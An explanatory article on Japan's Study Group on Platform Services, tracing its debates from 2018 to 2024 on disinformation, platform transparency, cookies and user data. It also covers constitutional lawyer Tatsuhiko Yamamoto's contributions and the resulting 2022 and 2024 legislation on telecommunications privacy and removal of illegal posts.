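# Tatsuhiko Yamamoto and Japan's Study Group on Platform Services: disinformation, user data and platform accountability

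## The study group and its first answer to disinformation, 2018 to 2020

From October 2018 to early 2024, the Study Group on Platform Services, a panel of outside experts, advised Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which oversees telecommunications and broadcasting. Its job was to work out what the Japanese state should ask of companies that run platforms, meaning services such as social networks, search engines, video sites and messaging apps that carry other people's content. Much of its work came to focus on disinformation, which is false or misleading information that people spread on purpose, and on how far a government may act against it without itself judging what citizens say.

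Tatsuhiko Yamamoto is a constitutional lawyer and a professor at Keio University in Tokyo. He joined the study group after it delivered its first full report in February 2020, so other people developed that report's position.

### Mandate and members

The ministry set up the study group as part of a larger review. In August 2018 it asked an advisory council to re-examine competition rules, infrastructure and consumer protection across telecommunications, and the study group started work that October, according to the ministry's *Final Report of the Study Group on Platform Services* (2020, the "2020 Final Report"). The ministry's *Terms of Reference* for the group names two subjects. The first is user data, meaning how telecommunications carriers and platforms, Japanese and foreign, treat private communications and personal information, and where the rules for them differ. The second is trust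 services, the technical means of proving who sent an electronic document and that nobody has altered it since. The list ends with an entry for "other" matters and does not include disinformation.

The open entry left room for fake news. It had become one of the group's main issues, chiefly because of events in Europe and the United States, by the time the group published an interim report in April 2019. In the report's key passage, which the ministry's *Summary of the Final Report* (2020) reprints, the group said that private, voluntary efforts should be the basis of the response and that it would look further into user literacy, fact-checking and the role of platforms. The group chose this starting point before it held most of its hearings on the subject, with fact-checkers, online media and the platforms themselves.

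A study group of this kind advises the ministry and has no binding power. Its members debate, and ministry officials serve as its secretariat and draft its report. The ministry can then issue guidelines or draft a bill, which only the Diet, Japan's parliament, can pass into law. At the meeting that adopted the 2020 Final Report, Yasuhiko Taniwaki, who headed the ministry's telecommunications bureau, told members that officials were already preparing a bill on one part of it. He added that no government panel had taken up fake news before, according to the ministry's minutes of the *18th Meeting* (2020).

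The members elected George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, as chair. Official English documents spell his first name Joji. The chair could add members later. The ministry's first *membership list* has twelve names, including lawyers, an economist, specialists in digital identity and a representative of a consumers' federation. Yamamoto was not on it, although three of the twelve held posts at Keio University.

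Ten members met on 20 December 2019 to go through the draft report, according to the ministry's minutes of the *17th Meeting* (2019), and ten met on 5 February 2020 to adopt it. The two attendance lists together name all twelve original members and nobody else. Yamamoto is not on either list, and so deserves no credit or blame for the 2020 Final Report.

### The legal background

Article 21 of Japan's Constitution guarantees freedom of expression, forbids censorship and protects the secrecy of communications. On a platform, freedom of expression covers what users post publicly and secrecy of communications covers what they send privately. The Telecommunications Business Act backs this secrecy with criminal penalties and with the minister's power to order a carrier to change its practices. A carrier ordinarily needs the user's specific and clear consent to use information protected by this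 secrecy.

Sanae Takaichi, then the minister, attended the end of the December 2019 meeting and said that these guarantees and the public's right to know prevented Japan from simply copying countries with laws against fake news. She said the rights can be limited where the public welfare requires it, but the standard for limiting them is high. She also said that false posts were already affecting elections, and that most campaign offices had no time to find them, check them and ask for their removal.

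Japanese law already provided a remedy for false posts that violated someone's rights, such as by defaming them. The Provider Liability Act of 2001 limits the damages a service owes for leaving up or taking down its users' posts. Fumio Shinpo, the group's deputy chair, pointed out at the same meeting that removal requests under this Act already dealt with defamation, damage to credit, invasion of privacy and copyright infringement.

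Most disinformation is not illegal. Defamation has a victim, who can complain, and a court can weigh the statement against that person's rights. A false claim about a medicine or an earthquake may have no particular victim, and banning it would require some authority to decide what is true. Ryoji Mori, a lawyer in the group, described fake news as harmful information rather than illegal information. After the Kumamoto earthquake of April 2016, police arrested someone who had posted that a lion had escaped from a zoo. The charge was obstruction of business by deception; telling a falsehood was not an offence in itself. Shinpo raised the further difficulty that many falsehoods are unintentional, such as reporting errors, rumours, misreadings, and satire that some readers take seriously.

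### What the group recommended

The firmest proposals in the 2020 Final Report concern private communications. Foreign companies offered webmail and instant messaging to people in Japan, and several had suffered large leaks of user data. The group wanted Japan's secrecy rules to apply to these companies exactly as they did to domestic carriers, partly to keep competition fair.

Enforcement was difficult because a ministry that exercises its powers on foreign soil may infringe another state's sovereignty. The group therefore proposed requiring foreign companies to register with or notify the ministry and to name a representative or agent in Japan, on whom the minister could serve orders. Companies would also have to report leaks and other serious incidents. Criminal penalties would be hard to apply to a company abroad, so the group proposed that the ministry publish violations instead. It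 also asked for guidelines on when the ministry would step in, for instance where a company had not explained its data policy clearly or had no proper process for complaints. Taniwaki's officials were preparing a bill for this part of the proposals. The group postponed rules for cookies and similar data from users' devices, along with the problem of people clicking through repeated consent requests, to the work that led to its 2021 Interim Report.

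The report proposed no law on disinformation. It used the word unusually broadly, to cover honest mistakes and partly inaccurate or unsupported claims on any topic, from elections to health. Its stated aim was narrower, to let people use online services with confidence, and it left national security and the integrity of elections to others.

The group considered four approaches: legislation, co-regulation (voluntary measures backed by legal rules), an industry code of conduct, or separate action by each company. It chose to begin with voluntary action by platforms and other private bodies, partly because of concerns about laws abroad. Germany required large social networks to delete plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to 50 million euros, and critics feared that networks would delete too much as a precaution. France gave judges 48 hours to rule on false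 claims during election campaigns, which opponents thought impossible. Singapore's government could order corrections itself, and its first order, in November 2019, concerned an opposition politician's post. At the December meeting, Kazuko Otani, a member from a research institute, cited that order as an example Japan should not follow.

The other reason was that the damage in Japan looked limited. Besides the Kumamoto lion, the group's main cases were an anonymous website attacking a candidate in Okinawa's 2018 election for governor and a commercial health site that had published unreliable medical articles. The members knew this evidence was thin. They asked officials and researchers to find out who creates false information in Japan, why, and which users spread it, and they asked platforms to supply the data.

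From the platforms the group wanted above all transparency. Each company should

- publish its rules on what it removes and why;
- publish the results, and an analysis of whether its measures work;
- give outside researchers the data they need;
- run a proper complaints process for users whose posts or accounts it removes.

Foreign companies already did some of this in the United States and Europe. The group complained that they often did not do it in Japan, or did it in English, or gave only worldwide totals. In March 2019, for example, Facebook worked with 55 fact-checking partners around the world but none in Japan. The group therefore asked for Japanese-language reports, figures for Japan and enough staff who could read Japanese.

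The ministry would help to convene a forum of platforms, experts, users and officials. The forum was meant to support a cycle in which companies explained what they did, the public and the press reacted, and the companies improved. If voluntary action failed, the government should consider a code of conduct or a requirement to report and publish, in either case covering only transparency. The state was to be extremely cautious about judging whether a particular post should stay up.

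### Where the members disagreed

The members were less uniformly cautious than they appear in the report. The ministry's *Main Opinions of Members* (2019), which compiles remarks from four meetings and attributes them by name, shows broad agreement that officials should not review individual posts, but much less agreement on related questions.

Natsuhiko Sakimura, of Nomura Research Institute, doubted that self-regulation alone could work, because spreading fake news is profitable, and suggested that the law impose a duty of care. Mori disagreed about content, arguing that the state should only set up the forum and receive reports. But Mori would have let the government act on how platforms select audiences and recommend posts, and was ready to ban political advertising that targets users by their behaviour. Toshihiro Matsumura, an economist, objected to limiting the government's role in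 advance, because a government that had promised only to listen could do nothing if the companies' reports revealed a problem. Matsumura also saw a drawback to transparency, since a company that must justify every removal in detail will remove content more slowly.

Naoto Ikegai, then at Toyo University, distinguished deleting speech from disclosing how a platform works, and argued that the state can press for disclosure without touching the content. Much of the chapter rests on this distinction, which allowed members with quite different views to sign the same text. The text keeps Matsumura's objection in the fallback clause but omits Sakimura's duty of care. But the group set no deadline and no test for deciding that voluntary action had failed, so the threat behind the compromise was vague.

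### The newspapers' reply

The ministry put the draft out for comment until 20 January 2020 and received 25 submissions, according to its *Result of Appeal for Opinions on Draft Final Report* (2020). In the chapters on user data and disinformation, officials responded only by moving one paragraph and correcting a misprint.

The Japan Newspaper Publishers and Editors Association's *Opinion on the Draft Final Report* (2020) is the fullest comment on disinformation among the material that survives in detail. The Association argued that platforms had largely caused the problem and should take responsibility for solving it. It opposed hasty government regulation as a danger to free expression, and asked for restraint even in the fallback measures of codes and reporting. It also rejected state funding for fact-checking, citing the need for independence.

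The Association's sharpest criticism was that the draft's definition covered both deliberate falsehood and honest error. It wanted the two separated because a newspaper can check a story thoroughly and still get it wrong. Japanese courts already allow for this in defamation cases, where a publisher with good reason to believe a report is not liable. The criticism was fair, but the study group kept its broad definition. The Association was not neutral, however. It wanted rules that would not apply to its own members, and it used the same submission to ask platforms to act more effectively against unlicensed copying of published work.

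### The Disinformation Forum

The forum was set up four months after the report. The Safer Internet Association's *Disinformation Forum* announcement (2020) cited the group's call for a framework for dialogue, and the Association, an internet industry body, served as the forum's secretariat. Shishido also chaired the forum. The Disinformation Forum's presentation of its work (2022) lists seven experts, Facebook, Google, Twitter and Yahoo as members, and the Newspaper Association, broadcasters, the ministry and the Consumer Affairs Agency as observers. LINE was not listed, although the ministry's survey had put its use at 82.3 percent in fiscal 2018, far above Twitter or Facebook.

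The Forum met ten times between June 2020 and January 2022, always in private. Its stated reason was to allow frank discussion, which is plausible given that four competing companies took part. But Otani had asked the study group for a forum with open debate, and the cycle of explanation and public pressure depended on people being able to watch. Instead, the public got an interim summary in March 2021, a symposium that June with more than 150 participants, and a final report in March 2022. The Newspaper Association's *On the Interim Summary of the Disinformation Forum* (2021) welcomed the summary as a first step.

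The Disinformation Forum's final report (2022) deals mainly with fact-checking and media literacy. Its most concrete result is a design for a Japanese fact-checking body that would draw money from as many different sources as possible, publish its methods, undergo regular outside review, and give priority to falsehoods that do quick or irreversible harm. By January 2022 the International Fact-Checking Network had accredited 102 organisations worldwide, none of them Japanese. Meta, Facebook's owner, required its fact-checking partners to have this accreditation. For media literacy, the Forum proposed independent measurement of what works and a shared portal for teaching material.

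The Forum achieved much less as a check on the platforms. The final report describes at length each company's measures, including labels on disputed posts, lower rankings and teaching videos, but gives no figures on whether any of them reduced the spread of false information in Japan. The Forum also dealt only with what individuals post on social media. It left out the press, and it left out propaganda by foreign states because private groups could hardly expose a government's operation on their own. Russia invaded Ukraine a month before the report appeared. By then the study group had already questioned the platforms again itself, for the 2021 Interim Report.

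## Yamamoto joins: questions to the platforms and the debate on user data, 2020 to 2023

Yamamoto probably joined the study group between 5 November 2020 and 25 February 2021. The ministry's minutes of the *19th Meeting* (2020), held on 2 July and the first after the 2020 Final Report, list all twelve original members as present and no other members. Yamamoto's name is also missing from the minutes of the *21st Meeting* (2020), held on 5 November, but appears in those of the *23rd Meeting* (2021), held on 25 February. Yamamoto may already have been a member in November and missed the meeting, so the earlier date is less certain than the later one.

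He soon attended regularly. The minutes of the *24th Meeting* (2021), the *28th Meeting* (2021) and the *29th Meeting* (2021) list him. Members discussed the draft of the 2021 Interim Report at the 29th meeting, so he shares responsibility for that report.

### The platforms report back

On 30 March 2021 the group reviewed what the platforms had done about disinformation since the 2020 Final Report. Yahoo, Facebook, Google and Twitter had five minutes each to present, according to the ministry's minutes of the *25th Meeting* (2021). LINE did not attend, explaining in a note that the ministry was formally demanding a report from it at the time. Facebook showed its slides only to the members, and Yahoo and Google withheld parts of their material from the public.

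The companies described many measures. Facebook removed posts that broke its rules, showed other misleading posts to fewer people, and had acted against more than 1.3 billion fake accounts in the last three months of 2020. Twitter labelled misleading posts about Covid-19 and had banned political advertising worldwide. Google ranked reliable sources higher in its search results. Yahoo, whose news service carries articles from about 380 publishers, screened each publisher before signing a contract and prominently displayed articles that debunked rumours.

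The platforms said much less about Japan. Ikegai complained that their written answers, except for Google's, hardly covered conditions in the country, and asked Facebook and Twitter whether they were withholding Japanese figures on removals or had never collected them. Facebook replied that its policy was not to publish figures by country. Twitter said that such data were hard to collect and that it had only global numbers, but that it had told its head office how much interest there was in Japan. Google had given the members some Japanese figures in confidence.

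Jean-Jacques Sahel, who handled content policy for Google in the Asia-Pacific region, thought that political disinformation had not yet had much effect on people in Japan. Sahel also said that Japanese users reasoned better about what they read than users in other countries, but offered no data for the comparison. But the Disinformation Forum's interim summary, which the group also had before it that day, cited a survey in which about 75 percent of the people who had come across any of nine debunked stories had believed them.

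Mizuho Information & Research Institute, which had studied the platforms' conduct during the 2020 American presidential election, also presented findings from Cornell Tech. Researchers there had collected tweets about unsupported claims of election fraud and sorted the users into five clusters, one of which consisted of about 30,000 users writing in Japanese. Twitter had suspended one of the top 20 accounts in that cluster, compared with 7 and 16 of the top 20 in two English-language clusters. Without figures for Japan, the group could not tell whether the Japanese accounts had broken fewer rules or Twitter had enforced its rules less strictly in Japanese.

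Sahel was more persuasive about what to count. The number of false posts is a poor measure of the size of the problem, because a false story that millions of people share may harm nobody, while one that reaches only a hundred may do serious damage. Mori partly avoided this difficulty by asking which kinds of post each company removed or restricted, on what grounds, and how many of each. Such figures would show how a company applied its rules, even if they could not measure the harm.

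### Yamamoto's questions

Yamamoto put his questions in writing, and Shishido read them out. There was a movement in several countries to make platforms pay publishers fairly for news, and in the question addressed to all four companies, Yamamoto asked how far this would help against disinformation.

Yahoo thought it would help. It already shared advertising revenue with publishers based on article views and also ran a separate payment programme. Facebook had no answer, but said that, as far as it knew, the debate in Australia over payment for news had not been about fake news. Google said the subject was too large for a short reply, but that working with reliable news organisations was an effective measure. Twitter valued its media partners and linked to their posts when it labelled doubtful information, but the partnership involved no payment.

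So only Yahoo really answered, and its answer has a weakness. Paying publishers by views helps keep them in business, but whether payment improves the news depends on what the platform pays for. Payment by views rewards the articles that attract the most readers, and a sensational article may attract more than a careful one.

Yamamoto, who chaired a panel on democracy that Yahoo's parent company had convened, also asked Yahoo how it screened publishers and whether it would make its criteria public. Yahoo's representative said that after a publisher applies and explains what it wants to supply, editors and business staff read its articles for about a month and raise any concerns before agreeing to a contract. The representative did not say what the criteria were or whether Yahoo would publish them.

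Google had given emergency grants to 28 Japanese news organisations during the pandemic, and Yamamoto asked how it had chosen them. Google promised a written reply.

The fullest answer came from Facebook, which was asked how it recognised fake accounts. Its software looks for patterns, such as a new account that immediately sends friend requests to people of other countries, languages and ages. It also checks the time of day, the internet address used for registration, and whether the same profile photograph appears on another account. Facebook publishes the number of fake accounts it finds each quarter and the share it catches before anyone reports them.

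Most of these questions were about platforms' decisions on the press, such as which publishers reach a large audience and which receive money. Platforms can shape what people read through these decisions without deleting any posts, so statistics on removals would not reveal them. At this meeting Yamamoto asked for the information but did not argue that the law should require it.

Mori accepted that each company should decide how to treat false posts, but in return wanted transparency enforced thoroughly, by legislation if necessary. Ikegai wanted a legal basis for transparency and continuous monitoring, and pointed to the European Union's proposed Digital Services Act. The proposal would require the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services at least once a year, take proportionate steps to reduce them, publish the results and undergo an outside audit. Regulators would have access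 to the data they needed to check compliance.

Itsuko Yamaguchi, an information law specialist at the University of Tokyo, thought it was risky to wait. If Japan could not establish what was happening on platforms in its own market, it could not design its own rules, and European rules might become the standard there by default. Because ministries and other public bodies increasingly relied on private platforms, Yamaguchi suggested that they write disclosure requirements into their contracts instead of accepting the companies' usual terms.

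### The 2021 Interim Report

The draft of the 2021 Interim Report was open for comment from 17 July to 20 August 2021. It drew 28 responses, 16 of them from individuals, according to the ministry's minutes of the *30th Meeting* (2021). The group said platforms should continue to remove posts voluntarily, and it called for extreme caution about any law that would require them to delete posts or punish them for leaving a particular post up.

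The group had become less patient about transparency. Some platforms had disclosed too little about how they dealt with online abuse, and the draft said that the state should consider some involvement if disclosure did not improve in substance. The 2020 Final Report had contained a similar warning, but the new draft linked it to the platforms' poor disclosure and to co-regulation, a model in which companies would publish what they did and the government would monitor them.

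In its August 2021 opinion, the Newspaper Association supported the demand for transparency but not the step that might follow. The draft applied co-regulation to "illegal and harmful" information without defining the term, and the Association feared that officials could apply it arbitrarily. It also wanted any system to distinguish abuse from legitimate criticism, including anonymous criticism, which can be useful to society. On disinformation, it opposed any state involvement and repeated its 2020 concern about honest errors in reporting.

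The Association responded to the draft's remark about the attention economy, in which services earn money by holding users' attention, whatever the quality of the content. An exciting falsehood can then earn more than a carefully researched article, so the Association asked platforms to ensure that content received its proper value and that reliable information circulated. These changes would help its members' business as well as their readers, but the problem it described is real, and payment by views can aggravate it.

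This time its comments changed the text. Officials kept the 2020 Final Report's caution about judging individual content and added that legal rules on disinformation require even more caution than rules on abuse. They also kept open the possibility of state involvement to secure transparency.

The Asia Internet Coalition, an association of large internet companies, asked what policy problem the ministry hoped to solve by collecting figures on requests to identify anonymous users. Mori replied at the meeting on 14 September that the need for such figures followed from the voluntary approach. He argued that a government that leaves the work to companies needs to know what they are doing, and that the alternative was to make rules and enforce them. The Coalition also warned that companies established abroad could cooperate only within limits. Mori rejected this, arguing that a company that serves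 consumers in Japan has to obey Japanese law as well as the law of its home country.

Other members were concerned about users whose posts are removed. Sakimura, who was absent, sent a note about people who receive a warning that does not identify the offending post. They cannot correct it, they lose their accounts, and then they cannot defend themselves because they still do not know what they did. Sakimura wanted platforms to give reasons and to let users appeal to a human in Japanese. Tamayo Kimura, who represented a consumers' federation, worried that companies or the authorities might remove whatever they found inconvenient. The group adopted the report that day without further changes.

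### Cookies and the double-regulation objection

The other half of the 2021 Interim Report dealt with user data, a topic the group had postponed in 2020. Much of the argument was about cookies. Mori's slides from November 2021 explain how they work. When a browser first visits a website, the site's server stores an identifier, such as "0123", in the browser. The browser sends the identifier back on its next visit, so the server recognises the browser.

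An advertising company can do the same through other people's sites. In Mori's example, a sports site contains an instruction to load an image from an advertising company's server. The browser automatically contacts that server and receives a cookie along with the image. If many sites carry its images, the company can follow browser 0123 across them and build up a reading history without learning who the reader is.

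Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information does not cover some of this data. It mainly covers information that identifies a person, although a 2020 revision added rules for passing certain other data about individuals to third parties. The study group therefore proposed a new concept, communications-related privacy, to protect data from users' devices even when the data names no one. Everyone who handled such data would have a duty to protect it. The group recommended revising the ministry's data protection guidelines for telecommunications and working towards legislation, using the European Union's draft ePrivacy Regulation as one model.

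The mobile carrier NTT Docomo and the Newspaper Association supported the idea. The association accepted that publishers had responsibilities here too, but warned that stricter privacy rules could strengthen the largest platforms. These platforms already hold vast amounts of data collected directly from their own users and depend less on data from elsewhere.

Other companies objected to being regulated twice. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, argued that the personal information law already covered privacy, and that a second law with the same purpose would put two authorities in charge of one subject. KDDI, another carrier, wanted the personal information law to come first, with telecommunications law covering only matters specific to that sector. The Asia Internet Coalition asked what anyone would gain from new rules for data that do not identify anyone. It said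 that if the concern was companies working out who owned a device, the 2020 revision had already dealt with it.

Officials answered that there was no duplication, because the Personal Information Protection Commission would remain responsible for matters under its own law. This settled who would enforce which rules, but left open why data that did not include a person's name needed protection.

Mori addressed that question at the September meeting. Telecommunications law had always protected privacy in its own way, Mori said, because secrecy of communications applies whether or not a message contains personal information, and nobody had called that double regulation. Mori still found the Coalition's question sharp, and accepted its premise that the proposal was not about working out people's identities. But Mori argued that a company that can recognise and reach the same person online has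 power over that person even if it cannot find them offline, and that other countries' laws had begun to reflect this. Mori thought the Coalition had exposed a defect in Japan's personal information law, which was too narrow in scope.

### Yamamoto's argument

Yamamoto spoke towards the end of the discussion and warned that his thoughts were not yet in order. He saw two existing ideas, personal information and secrecy of communications, expanding to take in cookies. He said they would collide or overlap at some point, and the group would need to decide what each law should do.

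He based his answer on the purposes of the two laws. The personal information law protects the rights and interests of individuals, so it matters a great deal whether data can be traced to a person. In his view, secrecy of communications also protects an objective interest, such as democracy, that belongs to society as a whole rather than to any particular user. Where the law protects an interest of that kind, it matters less whether data can be traced to someone, and regulation may be able to reach further.

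Yamamoto gave no worked example, but Mori's cookie can serve as one. Suppose browser 0123 visits several news sites during an election campaign and an advertising company records every article it opens. A lawyer concerned with individual rights will ask whether the company, or anyone who obtains its records, can connect 0123 with a person. If nobody can, the case for protection is weak. On Yamamoto's approach, it also matters whether people who expect this kind of recording still feel free to read and communicate as they like. If many do not, public debate suffers even though no reader is ever identified.

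This also explains how Yamamoto differed from Mori, who likewise said that secrecy of communications supports trust and free expression. Mori mainly objected that the personal information law was too narrow, which a broader definition would fix. If Yamamoto was right, telecommunications law would still be needed for a separate purpose after the definition changed. That is a stronger answer to the charge of double regulation, because the two laws would protect different interests.

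The argument has two difficulties. Secrecy of communications ordinarily restrains carriers and outsiders who intercept a message, but the advertising company in the example receives a request that the browser sent to it. An interest in democracy may be a good reason to regulate that company, but it does not mean the company intercepted anything. The objective interest also has no obvious limit, because almost any record of what people read could affect public debate, and Yamamoto offered no test for deciding which records matter enough.

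He did not claim to have solved this. He proposed treating privacy as the overarching concept and then reassigning roles among the various laws that serve it, a task he left for after the 2021 Interim Report. Shishido agreed that the theory needed more work, but also wanted companies to know what they had to do in practice. Shinpo returned to the problem of repeated consent requests, and pointed out that some sites design them to mislead people into agreeing.

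### The 2022 amendment

The Diet amended the Telecommunications Business Act in June 2022, and the new rule on user data took effect in June 2023. Article 27-12 applies when a website or app causes a user's device to send information about the user to an outside server, as the sports site does when it tells the browser to fetch the image. The operator must first tell the user what information the device will send, who will receive it and what they will use it for, or publish these details where the user can easily find them. It can instead obtain consent or offer a way to opt out. The rule exempts data that the service needs to function, and identifiers that return only to the operator that issued them.

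The amendment closely followed the study group's proposal in applying the duty whether or not the data identify anyone, so it covers a cookie containing only "0123".

In other respects the amendment fell well short of what the group had wanted, which was for everyone who handled data from users' devices to protect it. The amendment instead requires operators to be open about sending the data, and only if they run certain kinds of service, such as messaging, social networks, search engines, and sites that supply news or video. The rule does not cover a company's website about its own business, or an advertising company that merely receives the data. An operator that has given proper notice does not need anyone's consent. A sports news site can therefore keep sending its readers' browsing data to the advertising company as long as it says so on a page that they can easily find.

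## From voluntary disclosure to legal duties on illegal posts, 2022 to 2026

By the spring of 2022 the study group had questioned the platforms in three rounds of hearings, though no law obliged them to answer. The 2021 Interim Report had warned of state involvement if disclosure did not improve, so the hearing on online abuse on 7 March 2022, in which five companies took part, tested whether it had. Officials then proposed to mark each company's openness with symbols such as a circle, triangle or cross, according to the ministry's minutes of the *35th Meeting* (2022). The officials would look at whether the company published its rules, who was responsible in Japan, how many removal requests it received there, how many posts it removed, and whether it had analysed the effect.

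Mori thought the Japanese figures mattered more after a Meta whistleblower revealed in October 2021 that the company put far more resources into some languages and countries than others.

### Sogabe's three models and Yamamoto's position

At the same meeting, on 21 April 2022, Masahiro Sogabe, a constitutional lawyer at Kyoto University, described three ways for the state to regulate social networks. The first is to leave them to ordinary civil and criminal law, an approach Sogabe thought was close to Japan's and was reaching its limits. The second is to order them to delete illegal posts and punish them when they fail to do so. The third, co-regulation, is to give them a general duty to keep the flow of information in order, let them choose most of the means, and make them publish what they do.

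Sogabe's main objection to ordering deletions was that somebody has to decide whether a particular post was illegal and should have come down. If officials decide, the state is judging speech, and if every case goes to court, the procedure becomes very slow and costly. Sogabe worried less about companies deleting too much, which careful drafting of the law could limit. Co-regulation would also need a statute, but this would let the public see what the government was demanding. How well co-regulation worked would depend partly on how much a company cared about its reputation and whether it had competitors.

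Later in the same session, Yamamoto and Fujio Toriumi, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, presented a joint proposal on "information health", by which they meant a varied and balanced intake of information that gives people some immunity to fake news. Yamamoto insisted that the state must not prescribe what people read. He said people are free to read only what they like, and the state should only ensure that they can find variety if they want it. He wanted the largest platforms, among other things, to offer recommendations that do not rely on a profile of the user and to disclose how their algorithms rank content.

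He called for careful discussion of how much of this the law should require. Competing platforms may try to look after their users better than their rivals do, but only if users know what each platform does. He therefore thought the law should probably require at least transparency and accountability. He would leave the other measures mainly to the platforms, with outsiders checking and auditing the results. A year earlier, when he questioned the platforms about their dealings with publishers, he had not argued for a legal duty.

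He acknowledged that the argument depends on competition. A user whose friends and customers are all on one network may have no alternative even after learning that it treats users badly, so the outside audit matters more to that user than the freedom to choose.

Mori asked whether the proposal also covered advertisements, which can mislead users as easily as recommended posts. Yamamoto replied that it basically did not cover their content. He suggested that a review board inside each company could reject advertisements that capture attention unfairly. The company would have some freedom to set the standards, as long as it was open about them.

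Yamamoto was absent on 30 June 2022, when the group discussed the draft of the 2022 Second Report. The group adopted that report on 23 August 2022, at a meeting he was due to leave after about 50 minutes, and adopted the 2024 Third Report on 31 January 2024. The minutes of those two meetings record no remark by him. The two reports are therefore not evidence of his personal view.

### The 2022 Second Report

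The hearing had brought some improvement since February 2021, but the group still found disclosure insufficient, according to the ministry's minutes of the *38th Meeting* (2022). Progress on disinformation was limited, and the platforms had not established how much of it circulated in Japan. The group concluded that the ministry should quickly work out the details of state involvement, through either a mandatory code of conduct for companies or legislation.

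It gave both a legal and a practical reason for the change. Until then the ministry had only made requests, and it would need a legal basis to demand more. Mori thought a legal basis might suit the companies too, since they could find it hard to act on an informal request.

The group also explained more clearly why platforms should be transparent. A platform can fail by leaving up posts that break its rules or by removing posts that don't, and outsiders cannot see either failure unless it publishes its rules, decisions and handling of appeals. The state would check how platforms moderated speech but would not regulate the speech itself. The group remained extremely cautious about any duty to delete posts, especially for disinformation, but it wanted the ministry to consider transparency rules for disinformation that was also illegal or harmful.

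At the August meeting, Mori compared platforms to a chemical plant. A plant that pollutes must limit the damage at its own expense, and the state can set exact emission standards. Platforms also cause harm in the course of business, but Mori argued that the state should not set equally exact standards for speech and can only ask platforms to show what they are doing and let the public criticise it.

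The ministry received 29 opinions on the draft, according to its *Release of Second Report from Study Group on Platform Services* (2022). The Newspaper Association saw the draft's caution about removal duties as respect for free expression, but argued that neither officials nor politicians should intervene in individual content. It opposed any legal regulation of disinformation because the term is hard to define, and warned against casually extending transparency duties beyond platforms, according to the ministry's minutes of the *39th Meeting* (2022). On intervention in content, the group pointed to the caution already in its text. Mori said the group must keep the problem of definition firmly in mind. The group adopted the report that day.

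### Why the group turned to removal requests

In December 2022 the study group set up a working group on illegal and harmful posts, which concentrated on what happens when a victim asks a platform to remove a post. About two thirds of victims' requests for help from advice services concerned removal, according to the working group's draft, as quoted in the Japan Association of New Economy's *Opinion on the Working Group's Draft Directions* (2023).

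The study group had already heard why victims might prefer this route. In April 2022, UUUM, an agency for YouTubers and other online creators, told it that identifying an anonymous poster cost roughly 600,000 to 1 million yen. Sometimes the platform's records had expired before the agency could trace the poster. Creators who worked under a stage name also risked exposing their real one. A platform can remove a post under its own rules much faster than a court can order it to. But the working group found that those rules did not always reflect Japanese law or the harm done, and that victims had trouble finding where to request removal.

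The Association of New Economy objected that the ministry first had to establish the facts that made a law necessary. It cited the study group's 44th meeting, where members had heard that echo chambers and filter bubbles still had only a limited effect. That was a fair point about disinformation, but it had little bearing on defamation. The two-thirds figure was more relevant, though it measured what victims wanted rather than how often platforms had ignored them.

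### The 2024 Third Report

The group adopted the 2024 Third Report at its 52nd and last meeting. It proposed that large platforms should have to

- offer a removal procedure that is easy to find and works in Japanese;
- confirm that they have received a request;
- employ people who understand Japanese society;
- decide within a set period;
- tell the applicant the result and the reasons.

These duties would cover posts that infringe someone's rights, on services whose main purpose is to let strangers communicate. A second set would require platforms to publish their removal rules and results and to explain removals to the people who posted. It would apply to all removals, whatever the reason.

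The ministry received 76 opinions on the draft, according to its *Release of Third Summary of Study Group on Platform Services* (2024). Google, Facebook, Twitter and an industry body for social media companies wanted the duties limited to defamation and similar abuse, which they thought had been the working group's main focus. Officials replied that an abusive post can also infringe copyright or damage a business, and that the working group had considered illegal and harmful posts generally, according to the ministry's minutes of the *52nd Meeting* (2024). But they accepted that some infringements are harder to judge than others, and added a promise to draw up guidelines openly with the companies.

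Twitter obtained another change. The draft required platforms to announce new removal rules some time before applying them, which could have stopped them from acting in an emergency. The group made advance notice a requirement "in principle". Kimura, the consumers' representative, wanted some transparency about the emergencies too.

Twitter also argued that social media companies should act on defamatory posts only when a court ordered them to. Mori thought this was harsh on victims, because anyone who could not sue would have to put up with whatever people wrote. But Mori also saw a benefit in having the position on record, where the public could argue with it.

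The group left out a proposal to give victims a statutory right to demand removal. Courts already recognised such a right, but judges were still applying tests developed for print, and Mori wanted the law to restate the conditions for social media. The Newspaper Association approved of the omission, while an association of entertainment agencies wanted the right included. Looking back over the group's five years, Mori regretted that it had not confronted the platforms firmly enough.

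### How a week became the deadline

The Japan Association of New Economy's *Opinion on the Draft Third Report* (2024) quotes the group's two reasons for a deadline of about a week. First, more than 80 percent of people surveyed said they would find it unacceptable if a platform took longer than a week to respond. Second, the group judged that removal within about a week was reasonable in practice where a company knew of an infringement. It cited a 2012 Intellectual Property High Court judgment that accepted removal within eight days as reasonably prompt, in a case about goods on the online mall Rakuten that infringed the Chupa Chups trademark. The group also advised leaving some margin when setting the period.

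Neither reason establishes how long the deadline should be. The survey shows how long people will wait for a reply, which is a good reason to require companies to answer, but it does not show how long a careful decision takes. The Association said that the group had not taken proper account of the companies' experience, and that a court's approval of eight days does not make nine unreasonable. Others asked for limits from two days to more than two weeks. Twitter proposed one week, while Google and Facebook thought a uniform limit made no sense.

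Officials answered that the limit was not uniform, because a company could take longer if it needed to consult the poster or an expert, or had another unavoidable reason, and told the applicant so within the period. The deadline also did not require the company to remove the post, only to tell the applicant whether it had done so and give reasons.

The ministry put the proposals into a bill to revise the Provider Liability Act, and the Diet passed the bill in May 2024. The revised law, now called the Information Distribution Platform Act, allows the ministry to set a period of up to 14 days. The ministry chose seven days, one day less than the company took in the Chupa Chups case.

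### What the Act requires

The Act took effect on 1 April 2025. Its duties for large platforms apply only to companies that the minister designates, based on how many people post on a service. The service must also be mainly for communication between strangers, which excludes ordinary shopping sites, search engines and app stores. On 30 April 2025 the minister designated the first five companies: Google for YouTube, Meta for services including Facebook and Instagram, X, TikTok, and LY Corporation, the company formed from LINE and Yahoo Japan.

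A designated company must publish a way for victims to apply and must investigate each application without delay. It must also appoint specialists in infringement, such as lawyers or people who know Japanese social problems well.

Suppose an anonymous account on one of these services falsely accuses a named dentist of reusing needles. The dentist fills in the company's form in Japanese, identifies the post and explains why it is defamatory. The company must make clear when it received the application. It then checks the post against its own rules and the law, and within seven days tells the dentist whether it has removed the post and, if not, why.

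If the company cannot tell whether the accusation is true, it can ask the person who posted it or pass the case to a specialist. It must tell the dentist within the seven days that it is doing so, and send the result promptly once it has decided. If it removes the post, it must also notify the person who wrote it or make the reasons easy for that person to find. If it refuses, the post stays up and the dentist's next step is to go to court.

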